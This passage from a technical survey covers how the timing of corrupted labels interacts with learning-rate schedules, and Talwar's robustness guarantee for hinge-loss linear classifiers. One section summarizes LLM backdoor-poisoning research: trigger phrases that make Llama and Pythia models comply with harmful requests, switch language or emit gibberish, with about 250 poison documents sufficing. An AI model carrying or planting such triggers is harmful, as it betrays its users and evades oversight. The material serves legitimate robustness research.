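Neither of these theories starts from a network that has already fitted random labels. Damian and colleagues' theorem applies to such a network but only guarantees a flatter solution, so the evidence that further training repairs the network comes from their experiment.

Igl and colleagues also ran their gradual experiment with wrong labels redrawn every epoch, and test accuracy still stayed lower after all the labels were correct. Every label was wrong at first, and the set of images with corrected labels started small and grew slowly. Redrawing keeps a network from memorizing the wrong labels, but the network could still overfit to the few correct ones, much as it does when it first trains on a small part of the dataset.

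## Corrupted labels that arrive last

Corrupted labels often do the most harm at the end of training, because no clean data follow them. When a network trains on random labels first, later clean data can repair some or all of the damage. Late errors don't do the most harm if the step size has become small by then, or if further training wouldn't have repaired the damage anyway. A model with a single weight is enough to show the difference between these cases.

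### How later steps erase an error

Suppose a model multiplies its input x by a weight w, and SGD lowers the squared loss (wx − y)²/2 on one example at a time. For simplicity, let every input have the same value, so that the curvature of the loss is always c = x². The correct label is w*x, and the label at step t differs from it by an error e_t. A step of size η_t gives

w_{t+1} − w* = (1 − η_t c)(w_t − w*) + η_t x e_t

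The first term shrinks the deviation that earlier steps left behind, and the second adds the new error. By the last step, T, an error at step s has therefore changed the weight by

x e_s · η_s (1 − η_{s+1}c)(1 − η_{s+2}c) ⋯ (1 − η_T c)

If ηc stays at 0.01, every later step removes 1% of the remaining effect. An error 100 steps before the end keeps 37% of its effect, and one 500 steps before the end keeps 0.7%.

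Errors in the same direction add up. Suppose x is always 1, correct labels are 1, wrong labels are −1, and 100 of 1,000 training labels are wrong. The weight w ends near 0.8 if the wrong labels are spread evenly, at almost exactly 1 if they come first, and at −0.27 if they come last. The model's output has the wrong sign only in the last case. Ending with 69 wrong labels would be enough to make w negative, no matter how many correct ones came before.

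A shrinking step size can remove this recency effect entirely. With η_t = 1/(ct), the effect of an error at step s is proportional to

(1/(cs)) · s/(s+1) · (s+1)/(s+2) ⋯ (T−1)/T = 1/(cT)

The position s cancels, so all errors count equally. In the example with x = 1, the final weight is the average of the labels, so their order makes no difference.

This works only if the schedule matches the curvature. If the true curvature is twice what the schedule assumes, an error at the last step has twice the effect of one halfway through. If the true curvature is half what the schedule assumes, an error a quarter of the way through has twice the effect of one at the end. A network has many curvatures at once, so no single schedule of this kind can give all errors the same effect.

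### Decaying step sizes and averaged weights

The table shows the effect of 100 consecutive wrong labels at three points in a 1,000-step run. Each entry is the resulting shift in the final weight, as a percentage of the distance between the correct value and the wrong one. If the errors were spread evenly, the shift would be about 10% in every row but the last.

| Step size × curvature | First 100 steps | Steps 601–700 | Last 100 steps |
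|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | Under 0.01% | 3% | 63% |
| 1/t | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Falling evenly from 0.01 to 0 | 1% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.01 up to step 700, then 0.0001 | 0.1% | 62% | 1% |
| 0.01 throughout, averaging the last 500 weights | 0.2% | 19% | 7% |
| 0.00001 throughout (a nearly flat direction) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When the step size decays to zero, corrupted labels at the end of training do less harm than corrupted labels spread evenly throughout. The effects of early errors have time to fade, and the final errors barely move the weight, so the most influential labels come in between, about 316 steps before the end. In longer runs, this point comes after a larger fraction of training. With 100,000 steps and the same initial step size, it would come after about 97% of training.

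Averaging the weights from many steps has almost the same effect as decaying the learning rate, because an error near the end appears in only a few of the averaged snapshots. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) reports a similar equivalence in practical networks. Averaging improved models during training but helped less when the learning rate decayed to zero, and even well-tuned averaging couldn't fully replace decay. These experiments used ordinary data, so they don't directly measure protection against late wrong labels.

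Language models show the same dependence on the schedule when the late data are useful. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, studied AdamW, the most common optimizer for these models. At every step, AdamW shrinks all the weights slightly, by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The share of update i that remains in the final weights is therefore

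η_i λ (1 − η_{i+1}λ) ⋯ (1 − η_T λ)

This is the recency product with weight decay in place of curvature. The difference matters in flat directions, where weight decay gradually erases an old error that training on the data would leave in place.

Bergsma and colleagues measured the final model's loss on each training batch. A low loss meant the model had retained the batch well. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the model best retained data from before the drop, as in the fourth row of the table.

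They then trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each. A tenth of the tokens came from a mix rich in computer code, and each model saw this mix in a different tenth of training. Loss on new text from the mix was lowest when the model saw the mix just before the learning rate dropped. With a learning rate that decayed to zero, data seen slightly before the end of training was retained best.

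The product alone doesn't predict retention well early in training. Bergsma and colleagues had to add a factor that reduces the influence of early updates, because an update becomes less useful as the rest of the model changes. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mentions preliminary experiments with cosine learning-rate decay in which placing the most relevant data at the end was worse than spreading them evenly. If a model learns less from useful data at the end of such a schedule, wrong labels probably do less harm there too, but neither study tested this.

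### Flat directions and long memories

Along a flat direction, the curvature c is close to zero, so later steps erase very little of an error's effect. With η = 0.01 and c = 1, an error keeps 0.7% of its effect after 500 steps. With c = 0.001, it keeps 99.5%. The recency effect disappears, and if the step size decays, early errors do more damage than late ones. Random labels at the start of training can also leave lasting damage this way.

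A leftover error in the weights matters only if it changes predictions on new inputs. Moving the weights along a flat direction barely changes predictions on clean training examples, so it won't change them much on new inputs that resemble those examples either. Predictions might change a lot on inputs that share an unusual feature with the corrupted examples.

A model with many curvatures forgets neither as fast as the steep directions nor as slowly as the flat ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analyzed linear regression in a single pass through data whose label noise varies over time. They assumed that the j-th largest curvature falls like j^(−β), with β above 1. Noise that enters at a time u before the end then raises the final error in proportion to

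K(u) = (u + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β))

where u is the number of remaining steps times the learning rate. Take β = 2 and a learning rate of 0.01. After 1,000 more steps, u is 10 and about 3% of the noise's effect on the error remains. A single direction with a curvature of 1 would retain only about two billionths. Flat directions therefore give the model a much longer memory for errors, although recent ones still count most.

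At a constant learning rate and batch size, the cleanest data should therefore come last. But the order makes no difference if the batch size grows toward the end in proportion to the square root of K, which in the example above is a roughly sixfold increase over the last 1,000 steps. Like the 1/(ct) step size, larger batches reduce each example's effect on the weights.

Zhitao Zhu and colleagues also optimized the batch size and the data order together. If the target is easy enough that noise is the main obstacle, many orders work equally well, as long as batches are smaller for the clean data. If the target is hard to learn, the noisy data should come first. All of this assumes that the errors average to zero. Larger batches wouldn't cancel a systematic error, such as labeling every whale "fish".

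### Influence in networks

For a network, the curvature c becomes a matrix H, and each factor 1 − ηc becomes I − ηH. Jiachen Wang and colleagues used the product of these factors to estimate the effect of removing one example, whose gradient at its own step is g_s. To compute this product, they replaced each H with a sum of products of the example gradients in that batch. Each later example then removes part of g_s along its own gradient. It removes a lot if its gradient is similar or opposite to g_s, and nothing if the two are perpendicular. For instance, a text about quantum computing loses influence if the model later trains on many others on the subject, and keeps it if there are few.

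The same reasoning suggests that training on clean data undoes the effect of a wrong label only if the data include similar inputs. A wrong label on a common kind of image affects the classifier more when it comes late, but a little more training would remove the extra effect. If the image is of a rare kind, the wrong label may have nearly the same effect whenever it appears in training.

Wang and colleagues checked the method by retraining a small MNIST network without individual examples, and the estimates closely tracked the measured changes. They then applied it to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. As already mentioned, influence was high at the very start of training and again toward the end.

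The early peak occurs because gradients are large at first and then shrink quickly, so later training can't fully erase the first updates. After that, gradients change slowly, and earlier texts have had more time to lose their influence.

They also tested the pattern by choosing better training batches during only part of the run. Doing this in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing it throughout. Doing it only in the opening phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit, so the beginning mattered more for its length than the end did.

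The late rise may overstate how much the last texts affected the model, because Wang and colleagues divided each score by the learning rate, which hides the effect of a decaying schedule. They also used a formula for SGD, although language models usually train with optimizers such as AdamW.

Another measure of influence peaks at a different point in training. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) measured how far each example moved a model toward its final weights. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, this movement was greatest around step 40,000 of 143,000. Near the end, 8 to 10% of examples moved the model away from its final weights, compared with at most about 1% during most of the first half.

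The two results are compatible. A late step can be short and still have a lasting effect on the loss, because no later steps undo it. But anyone claiming that late examples are the most influential needs to specify how they measure influence.

### Damage in the middle of training

Some examples matter most while the network is learning a particular distinction. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer linear network to predict the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

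The effect of one example on another changed during training, and even reversed. Training on the dog initially helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made the sparrow harder to learn.

To test whether timing mattered, Lee and colleagues removed individual examples during short stretches of training. Removal changed the loss most when it coincided with the example's estimated peak influence. They explain these peaks by treating each stage as a switch between two solutions. If the probability of the new solution is π, the influence of example i on example j includes a term of size

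π(1 − π) × (change in i's loss) × (change in j's loss)

where the changes are the differences in average loss between the two solutions. The term is largest halfway through the switch, when π is one half, and it is largest for examples on which the solutions disagree most.

If wrong labels behave similarly, a mislabeled dog image could do the most damage while the network is learning to separate dogs from cats, whether that happens early or late in training. The experiment doesn't test this, because it removed correct examples from a very small network's training data instead of adding mislabeled ones.

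### Wrong labels late in federated training

Researchers have tested the timing of wrong labels more directly in federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided CIFAR-10 among 50 participants. Each of the 200 training rounds used five of them. A tenth of the participants labeled every image of one class as another, such as dogs as cats.

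When the mislabeling stopped at round 75, the network soon recovered and ended with about the same recall as a network trained on clean labels. Recall is the share of images from the affected class that the network classifies correctly. When the mislabeling started at round 75 and continued to the end, final recall was about 10% lower in the CIFAR-10 example.

The late condition also had more corrupted rounds, 125 instead of 75, so this comparison can't separate timing from quantity. A comparison of the final round is more informative. The table gives final recall for the mislabeled class, averaged over ten runs, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images:

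| Dataset and wrong label | Final round all clean | At least one mislabeling participant in final round |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, airplane as bird | 82.5% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, automobile as truck | 89.4% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, dog as cat | 73.1% | 57.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trouser as dress | 96.3% | 84.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, coat as shirt | 89.6% | 51.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirt as T-shirt | 73.2% | 49.8% |

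A single round thus made an average difference of 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST. This recency effect was strong but short-lived, since recall returned to normal during training as soon as the server drew a round with fewer mislabeling participants.

In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared corruption in the first 120 rounds with corruption in the last 60. The late corruption did more harm even though it lasted half as long, so the amount of corruption can't explain the difference. But corruption that began too close to the end had little effect, because the network usually needed several rounds to learn the wrong labels. The damage could last for 30 to 50 rounds after the corruption stopped, much longer than Tolpegin and colleagues observed. One likely reason is that participants who mislabeled their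 data supplied most of the updates in this experiment.

Wei and colleagues suggest two causes for the late harm. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. The other is that updates from correct labels shrink as the network learns, while those from wrong labels stay about the same size. Wrong labels would then account for a larger share of the gradient in the last 60 rounds than in the first 120. Both causes could contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

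The harm in these experiments was specific to the mislabeled class. Tolpegin and colleagues found that when 10% of participants mislabeled examples, recall for the classes not involved changed by at most 0.34% in total. Even when 40% of participants mislabeled dogs as cats and recall for dogs fell to zero, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

### Corrupted examples in language models

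*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters when corrupted examples appear during fine-tuning, using the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The corrupted examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers changed the inputs as well as the answers, so this goes beyond label corruption. The model saw each example once.

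| Position of corrupted examples | Constant learning rate | Linearly falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread throughout | Most effective | Most effective |
| All at the end | About as effective with 100 or more examples, ineffective with 20 | Ineffective |
| All at the start | Conflicting accounts | Mostly ineffective |

The one-weight model predicts the failure at the end of the falling schedule, and Souly and colleagues also attribute it to the small learning rate. The results at a constant rate are harder to explain, because the model predicts that corrupted labels do the most harm at the end.

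The number of training steps may be part of the explanation. With a batch size of 32, 20 corrupted examples and their 20 matching clean ones fill fewer than two batches. When spread out, the same corrupted examples could affect up to 20 separate steps. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that each corrupted example had less effect when more of them were packed into each batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of steps to learn the behavior.

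Earlier clean training also made the model harder to corrupt. It took fewer corrupted examples to corrupt the model at the end of a run with 1,000 examples than at the end of a run with 10,000. In the one-weight model, by contrast, 69 wrong labels are enough no matter how many correct ones came before. Souly and colleagues don't have a good explanation for the difference, but suggest that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a region where the behavior is harder to learn.

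Their accounts of corruption at the start don't agree. They write that 20 corrupted examples were enough at the start but not at the end, and conclude that later clean training didn't completely remove the behavior. But in the caption to their results, they call corruption at the start "mostly ineffective". Both could be true if the 20 examples left only a partial effect, but they don't say this. They do clearly show that the behavior had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples, however many corrupted examples the model had seen at the start. So the experiment supports a recency effect for 100 or more corrupted examples at a constant learning rate, but leaves the case of 20 unresolved.

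In pretraining, the amount of earlier clean data did not affect how quickly the model learned from corrupted examples. Souly and colleagues took copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and trained each copy on text that switched from English to German after a trigger phrase. At the same learning rate, all three learned to switch after about four corrupted batches. The experiment did not measure how much of this behavior would have survived to the end of training.

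When they continued training the last copy on clean text, the behavior faded roughly logarithmically, much slower than the exponential decay in the one-weight model. A mixture of steep and flat directions would produce this slow forgetting. Clean examples directly related to the behavior remove it faster. In a separate test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, at most 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate of a similar trigger to below 30%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that similar examples erase one another's influence.

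The same idea could explain the study's main result, that the number of corrupted examples matters much more than their share of the data. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 corrupted documents were enough to make the models output gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Ordinary text almost never includes the trigger, so the model's response to it is close to a flat direction of the loss on clean data, and training on clean text does little to change it.

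All of these are targeted behaviors, so they are weak evidence about overall accuracy. The corrupted Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the original on all eight standard benchmarks.

### Damage that grows throughout pretraining

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) examined overall quality instead. They mixed corrupted text into pretraining at a constant rate ε and measured the increase in perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, so lower is better. The relative increase was close to Cε^a, where a wasn't a whole number and both C and a changed during training.

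The exponent a should be 2 if training reaches the minimum of a smooth loss. A small amount of corruption then moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of that distance, so halving the corruption should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues propose that language models depart from this because training ends before the weights have converged along the flat directions of the loss.

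Adding up the recency product over a whole run shows how this works. If errors of the same kind occur at a constant rate, their total effect along a direction with curvature c is proportional to

(1 − e^(−ct)) / c

where t is the training time, meaning the number of steps times the step size. For a curvature of 1, this is already close to its limit of 1 at t = 5. For a curvature of 0.001, it is about 10 at t = 10, 95 at t = 100 and 632 at t = 1,000. Steep directions soon reach a balance between new errors and forgetting, while flat ones keep accumulating errors.

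Halder and colleagues assume that very flat directions are common enough for the total shift caused by corruption to grow like t^γ. Meanwhile, the part of the clean signal that the model hasn't yet learned shrinks like t^(−β), with β larger than γ. Two of the terms in the resulting damage are proportional to

ε t^(γ − β) and ε² t^(2γ)

The first term comes from corruption interfering with what the model still has to learn, so it fades. The second is the damage from the corruption itself, and it grows. When these terms dominate, the damage falls until a time of about ε^(−1/(β + γ)) and then rises. If β = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, reducing the corruption rate tenfold makes this turning point come 4.6 times later. The damage at the turning point is proportional to ε^(2β/(β + γ)), or ε^(4/3) in this example, which would explain an exponent that isn't a whole number.

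If the clean evaluation text differs enough from the training text that even clean training wouldn't minimize the evaluation loss, the damage grows from the beginning, at first like ε t^γ. Halder and colleagues think this describes their smaller models.

The link to language models is tentative. The researchers found many very flat directions in one model with 168 million parameters, but they describe the connection as a modeling hypothesis. They also have to assume that the models trained for about as long as the turning point requires.

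Even if the theory is right, damage that grows over time doesn't imply a recency effect. Corruption entered at the same rate throughout these runs. Along a flat direction with a constant step size, each corrupted example adds about the same amount of damage whenever it arrives, so the total can grow until the end without the last examples doing more harm than the first.

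## A guarantee for linear classifiers trained with hinge loss

The order of the examples can't matter if training always ends at a point that depends only on the dataset. Training a linear classifier to the minimum of a convex loss comes close to this. Talwar proved that if the data meet certain conditions, a linear classifier that minimizes the hinge loss classifies almost all clean examples correctly, even after an adversary has flipped a constant fraction of the training labels. Some such conditions are necessary, because linear classifiers can fail badly without them.

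### Datasets on which linear classifiers fail

In the worst case, finding a good linear classifier under adversarial label noise is computationally hard. Suppose the best one disagrees with 1% of the labels in d dimensions. According to Talwar's summary of known results, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a linear classifier whose disagreement is within a factor of 2^(log^(1−ε) d) of that 1%. This factor grows without limit as d increases. Under slightly stronger assumptions, allowing the algorithm to output other kinds of classifier doesn't help much.

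Random flips are milder, but they can still defeat common methods. Boosting combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote, adjusting the weights step by step to lower a loss. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved their three-point theorem for boosting with a wide class of convex losses. The dataset has four examples, two of them identical, and all have the true label +1. Here γ is a small number:

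| Example | Input | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | (1, 0) | 1 |
| "Puller" | (γ, 5γ) | 1 |
| "Penalizer" | (γ, −γ) | 2 |

A classifier with θ = (1, 0) gets all four examples right. But a high score on the large-margin example produces a large loss on its flipped copies, so training keeps the first weight small. It raises the second weight instead, which increases the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's. The trained classifier misclassifies both penalizers, so its error is 50%. Neither early stopping nor a limit on the total size of the weights prevents this.

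The theorem requires a smooth loss, so it does not cover hinge loss, which has a corner at a score of 1. However, *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that hinge loss fails on the same kind of data. With γ = 0.1 and 20% flips, hinge loss has its minimum at θ = (1, 1.8), where the large-margin example and the puller each score 1 and the penalizers score −0.08. With 1% flips, the same failure occurs only if γ is below about 0.004.

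Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, give an even simpler example of failure, with three inputs on a line. The inputs 5 and 10 have the true label −1, and 11 has the true label +1. The classifier gives an input x the score wx + b. On clean data, w = 2 and b = −21 give scores of −11, −1 and 1, so the hinge loss is zero.

Now let each label flip with probability 0.3. If m is an example's score multiplied by its true label, its expected loss is

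0.7 · max(0, 1 − m) + 0.3 · max(0, 1 + m)

This is lowest at m = 1, where it equals 0.6, and it rises by 0.3 for every unit above that. The table compares three classifiers:

| w and b | Boundary | m at 5 | m at 10 | m at 11 | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −21 | 10.5 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 0.2 and −2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 1/3 and −8/3 | 8 | 1 | −0.67 | 1 | 0.82 |

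The classifier in the last row has the minimum loss, but it misclassifies the input 10. No classifier with its boundary between 10 and 11 has a loss below 0.84. The input at 5 causes this error, even though it is the easiest to classify. A confident score there incurs a large loss when the label is flipped, so the slope w has to be small. With a small slope, the scores at 10 and 11 are close together, and the loss is lower if both are positive.

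A model that could set each example's score separately would give every example m = 1 and make no errors. The failure therefore requires a linear model as well as a convex loss. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, similarly attribute Long and Servedio's result to the linear model, not to the loss or the algorithm.

Manwani and Sastry also tested hinge loss on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, using two classes that a linear classifier can separate. Accuracy on the true labels fell from 98.7% without noise to 83.7% with 30% of labels flipped. Directly minimizing the number of training errors gave 97.1% at the same noise level, but this is computationally hard on larger problems.

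These counterexamples put all the data on a few points. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, prove that hinge loss can fail even when the inputs are spread evenly over a disc. They compare the true boundary with a second boundary at a small angle to it. The opponent leaves labels correct where the two boundaries agree and the true one is nearer, and flips all other labels with some small probability. A flipped label adds more loss the farther its point is from the boundary, so this noise raises the loss of the true boundary more than that of the second. However small the flipping probability, there is an angle at which the hinge minimizer isn't the true boundary, no matter how much data there is.

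Averaging the signed inputs, as the unhinged loss does, also fails on such data. If 10% of the labels flip in two opposite quadrants and none in the others, the boundary tilts by about 6 degrees and misclassifies 3.5% of the disc. Awasthi and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that avoids such errors by repeatedly minimizing hinge loss in narrower and narrower bands around the current boundary, but their proof requires a flipping probability below about two in a million.

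### Margin, dense pancakes and the sum norm

Talwar's guarantee uses three quantities to rule out these cases. Let n be the number of training examples, η the fraction that are corrupted, and O the set of corrupted examples. Each input has length at most 1, and each label is +1 or −1.

The first quantity is the margin, γ. Every correctly labeled example must be at least γ away from the ideal boundary, so y v·x ≥ γ, where v is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary. Training minimizes the total hinge loss over all θ of length at most 1/γ. This is a form of the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. The length limit is just large enough to allow the ideal classifier, θ = v/γ, which gives every correctly labeled example a score of at least 1 and therefore no loss.

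The second quantity measures how isolated the examples are. Choose any direction and line up the examples by their position along it, reversing the sign for those labeled −1. Most examples should then have many others close by. The region around an example is thin in the chosen direction and unlimited in all the others, which is why Talwar calls it a pancake. For a direction u and an example (z, y_z), the pancake contains every (x, y) with

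|y u·x − y_z u·z| ≤ τ

A pancake is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the correctly labeled training examples. The condition is that, for every direction, all but a fraction β of clean examples have ρ-dense pancakes. In practice, it only has to hold in the direction of the trained θ, and one could check this on a set of clean examples.

The third quantity limits how strongly the corrupted examples can pull together:

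HerSumNorm(O) = max over subsets O′ of O of ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖

where the sum runs over the examples in O′ and uses their corrupted labels. "HerSumNorm" stands for hereditary sum norm, and "hereditary" refers to the maximum over all subsets.

The theorem says that if τ is at most γ/2 and

(1 − η) ρ √(γ² − τ²) n > HerSumNorm(O)

then the trained classifier is right on at least a fraction 1 − β of clean examples.

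Long and Servedio's dataset fails this test. With γ = 0.1 and 20% flips, the pancake around a penalizer may contain only the two penalizers, which are half of the data. With τ = 0, the left side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 per training example. The flipped copies of the large-margin example alone contribute 0.2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.05 to the right side. These flips have such a large effect because the large-margin example is ten times as far from the boundary as the others.

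### Why the proof doesn't need a small loss

The usual way to prove that a classifier is accurate is to show that its loss is small. Hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so the average loss is an upper bound on the error rate. This bound is weak when some labels are wrong. If 10% of labels are flipped, even the ideal classifier θ = v/γ has a loss of at least 2 on each flipped example, so its average loss over all examples is at least 0.2. The bound therefore can't rule out an error rate of 20%.

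Talwar's proof instead uses the fact that at the minimum, the pulls of all the examples must balance. Suppose the trained θ misclassifies a clean example z that has a dense pancake:

1. The score of z is zero or negative. Everything in its pancake has a position along θ of at most τ, which is no more than γ/2. Since θ is no longer than 1/γ, the scores in the pancake are at most one half.
2. Hinge loss gives full weight to every example with a score below 1. Each correctly labeled example in the pancake therefore pulls θ toward v with a strength of at least γ. Together they pull with at least (1 − η)ργn.
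3. All other correctly labeled examples either pull toward v too or have no weight.
4. The corrupted examples have weights between 0 and 1, so they can't pull back with more than HerSumNorm(O).

If the pull toward v is stronger, moving θ in that direction lowers the loss, so θ wasn't the minimum. The trained classifier therefore can't misclassify z. The inequality has √(γ² − τ²) instead of γ because θ may already have the maximum length. In that case, only pulls perpendicular to θ have to balance, and each example in the pancake contributes at least √(γ² − τ²) to them.

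With hinge loss, the classifier can be accurate even when mislabeled examples have nearly all the gradient weight. If they pull the boundary too close to a large group of clean examples, the clean examples regain their full weight and push it back.

The proof also works for other losses, including some that aren't convex, if their slope is at least 1 below a score of one half, never more than L, and zero above a score of 1. Cross-entropy qualifies if it is rescaled and made flat above a score of 1. Its L is then about 2.6, so the norm of the corrupted examples' sum has to be about 2.6 times smaller than with hinge loss.

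### Why the dimension cancels

In d dimensions, a random input of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction, so even a randomly placed boundary is about that far from most inputs. Talwar requires a margin of C/√d, which is larger by only a constant factor C.

An opponent who flips m labels adds m vectors of length 1 to the sum. If they all pointed the same way, the sum would have a length of m. But the opponent has to work with the inputs in the dataset, and these point in many directions. Talwar bounds the length of the sum, up to a constant, by

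√m + mμ + m log(2n/m)/√d

where μ is the largest distance of a cluster's center from the origin. The logarithm reflects the opponent's freedom to choose the inputs that are best aligned. With random flips it disappears. If μ is also of order 1/√d and m is at least about d, the whole sum is roughly m/√d. Both sides of the inequality are then proportional to n/√d, so the dimension cancels.

For example, suppose the data form two Gaussian clusters, one on each side of the boundary, with centers 8/√d from it and a standard deviation of 1/√d in every dimension. Let the margin be 5/√d. About 0.1% of clean examples fall within the margin, and we can count them as corrupted. With τ = 2.5/√d, 98.8% of pancakes contain at least half of the data.

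If the opponent flips 10% of the labels, its best choice is the examples farthest from the boundary, as with the ten emails. Their average distance is about 9.8/√d, so the sum norm is about 0.98n/√d. Even if all the flipped examples came from one pancake, correctly labeled examples making up 40% of the dataset would remain in it, and their pull would be 0.4 × 0.87 × 5n/√d, or about 1.7n/√d.

The table gives these quantities per training example, assuming that the dataset is large enough for sampling variation to be negligible. It also shows what happens if the opponent can choose the inputs as well, up to a length of 1:

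| Dimension | Margin | Pull of correct examples | Pull of 10% flipped labels | Pull of 10% chosen inputs | Flipped labels tolerated | Chosen inputs tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.1 | 15% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.0098 | 0.1 | 15% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.2% |

With 15% of labels flipped, the classifier misclassifies at most about 1.4% of clean examples in any of these dimensions. A larger margin would reduce this bound quickly, because the required margin grows only with the logarithm of 1/β.

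If the opponent can choose the inputs, all the corrupted examples can point in the same direction, so their pull doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. The classifier then tolerates a corrupted fraction only on the order of the margin. The gap between flipped labels and malicious noise is therefore much larger in high dimensions than in the one-weight spam filter.

Talwar's theorem for flipped labels covers clusters with log-concave distributions, a family with thin tails that includes the Gaussian. It doesn't give a number for the fraction of flips it tolerates. The number of clusters must also stay small. With k equal clusters, the guaranteed density of a pancake falls to ρ/k, and an opponent who can flip more than 1/k of the labels can relabel an entire cluster.

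The number of examples must be at least of order d, the number of dimensions. By contrast, linear classifiers can fit every wrong label harmlessly only when there are far more dimensions than examples.

### Data order and stopping time

The theorem covers every θ that minimizes the total loss within the length limit, even if there are several. The total loss is a sum over the dataset, so changing the order of the examples doesn't change its minimum. The stopping time doesn't appear in the theorem.

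The guarantee also holds at any θ where the gradient is small enough, if the inequality has some slack. Talwar notes that SGD on a suitable smooth loss would reach such a point. After that, as long as the gradient stays small, further training on the same flipped labels can't raise the error on clean examples above β. Wrong labels therefore don't always cause serious harm late in training.

The theorem doesn't rule out smaller late effects. The classifier might have been slightly better before it reached the minimum, and the theorem doesn't cover comparisons with earlier stopping times. It also doesn't apply if training ends with a long stretch of corrupted examples, which can move θ far from the minimum for the whole dataset, as in the one-weight model.

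### Later extensions

The rate of malicious noise that Talwar's guarantee tolerates shrinks with the margin. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) removes this limit by weighting the examples before minimizing the hinge loss. An algorithm chooses the weights so that the weighted examples don't vary too much in any direction. Corrupted inputs that all point the same way would create a large variance in that direction, so the algorithm must remove most of their weight. If the variance is at most of order 1/d in every direction, the corrupted examples can pull with strength at most about n√(η/d). Both sides of the inequality are then proportional to 1/√d again, so the method can tolerate a constant fraction of malicious examples.

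However, Shen proves this only for noise rates up to 2^(−32), or about one example in four billion. In the two-cluster example, Talwar's original guarantee allows a higher rate of malicious noise for dimensions below about 10²⁰. Shen made little effort to optimize the constant, but writes that this approach can't bring it close to one half.

*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the weighted method to problems where only a few input features matter. The proof requires the pancake condition only for a restricted set of directions.

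*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) covers inputs with binary features. Its algorithm also minimizes a convenient loss over weight vectors of limited length. But its proof compares the trained classifier's loss with the best classifier's, which is closer to the traditional approach than to Talwar's balance of pulls.

*Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (Adhikari and Zeng, 2026) extends the guarantee to more than two classes and to an opponent who sees the whole clean dataset before replacing some of it. Shen's analysis assumes that the remaining clean examples are an independent random sample, which isn't true if the opponent can choose which ones to remove. Adhikari and Zeng's algorithm clusters the inputs, discards every example whose label differs from the majority in its cluster, and then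 minimizes hinge loss.

Adhikari and Zeng also allow clusters with much heavier tails, but they then require a larger margin. For two classes and a target error of 1%, the margin must be at least 113 times the scatter in each direction, compared with 50 times for log-concave clusters. With k classes, the theorem allows a noise rate of 1/(4,096k²), which is one example in about 16,000 for two classes and one in about 410,000 for ten. At these rates, the opponent can't make wrong labels outnumber correct ones in any cluster of the required size, so discarding the minority labels is safe. In a cluster with mostly wrong labels, like the leather jackets, the same step would discard the correct ones.

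## A guarantee for networks of any width, and how the guarantees compare with experiments

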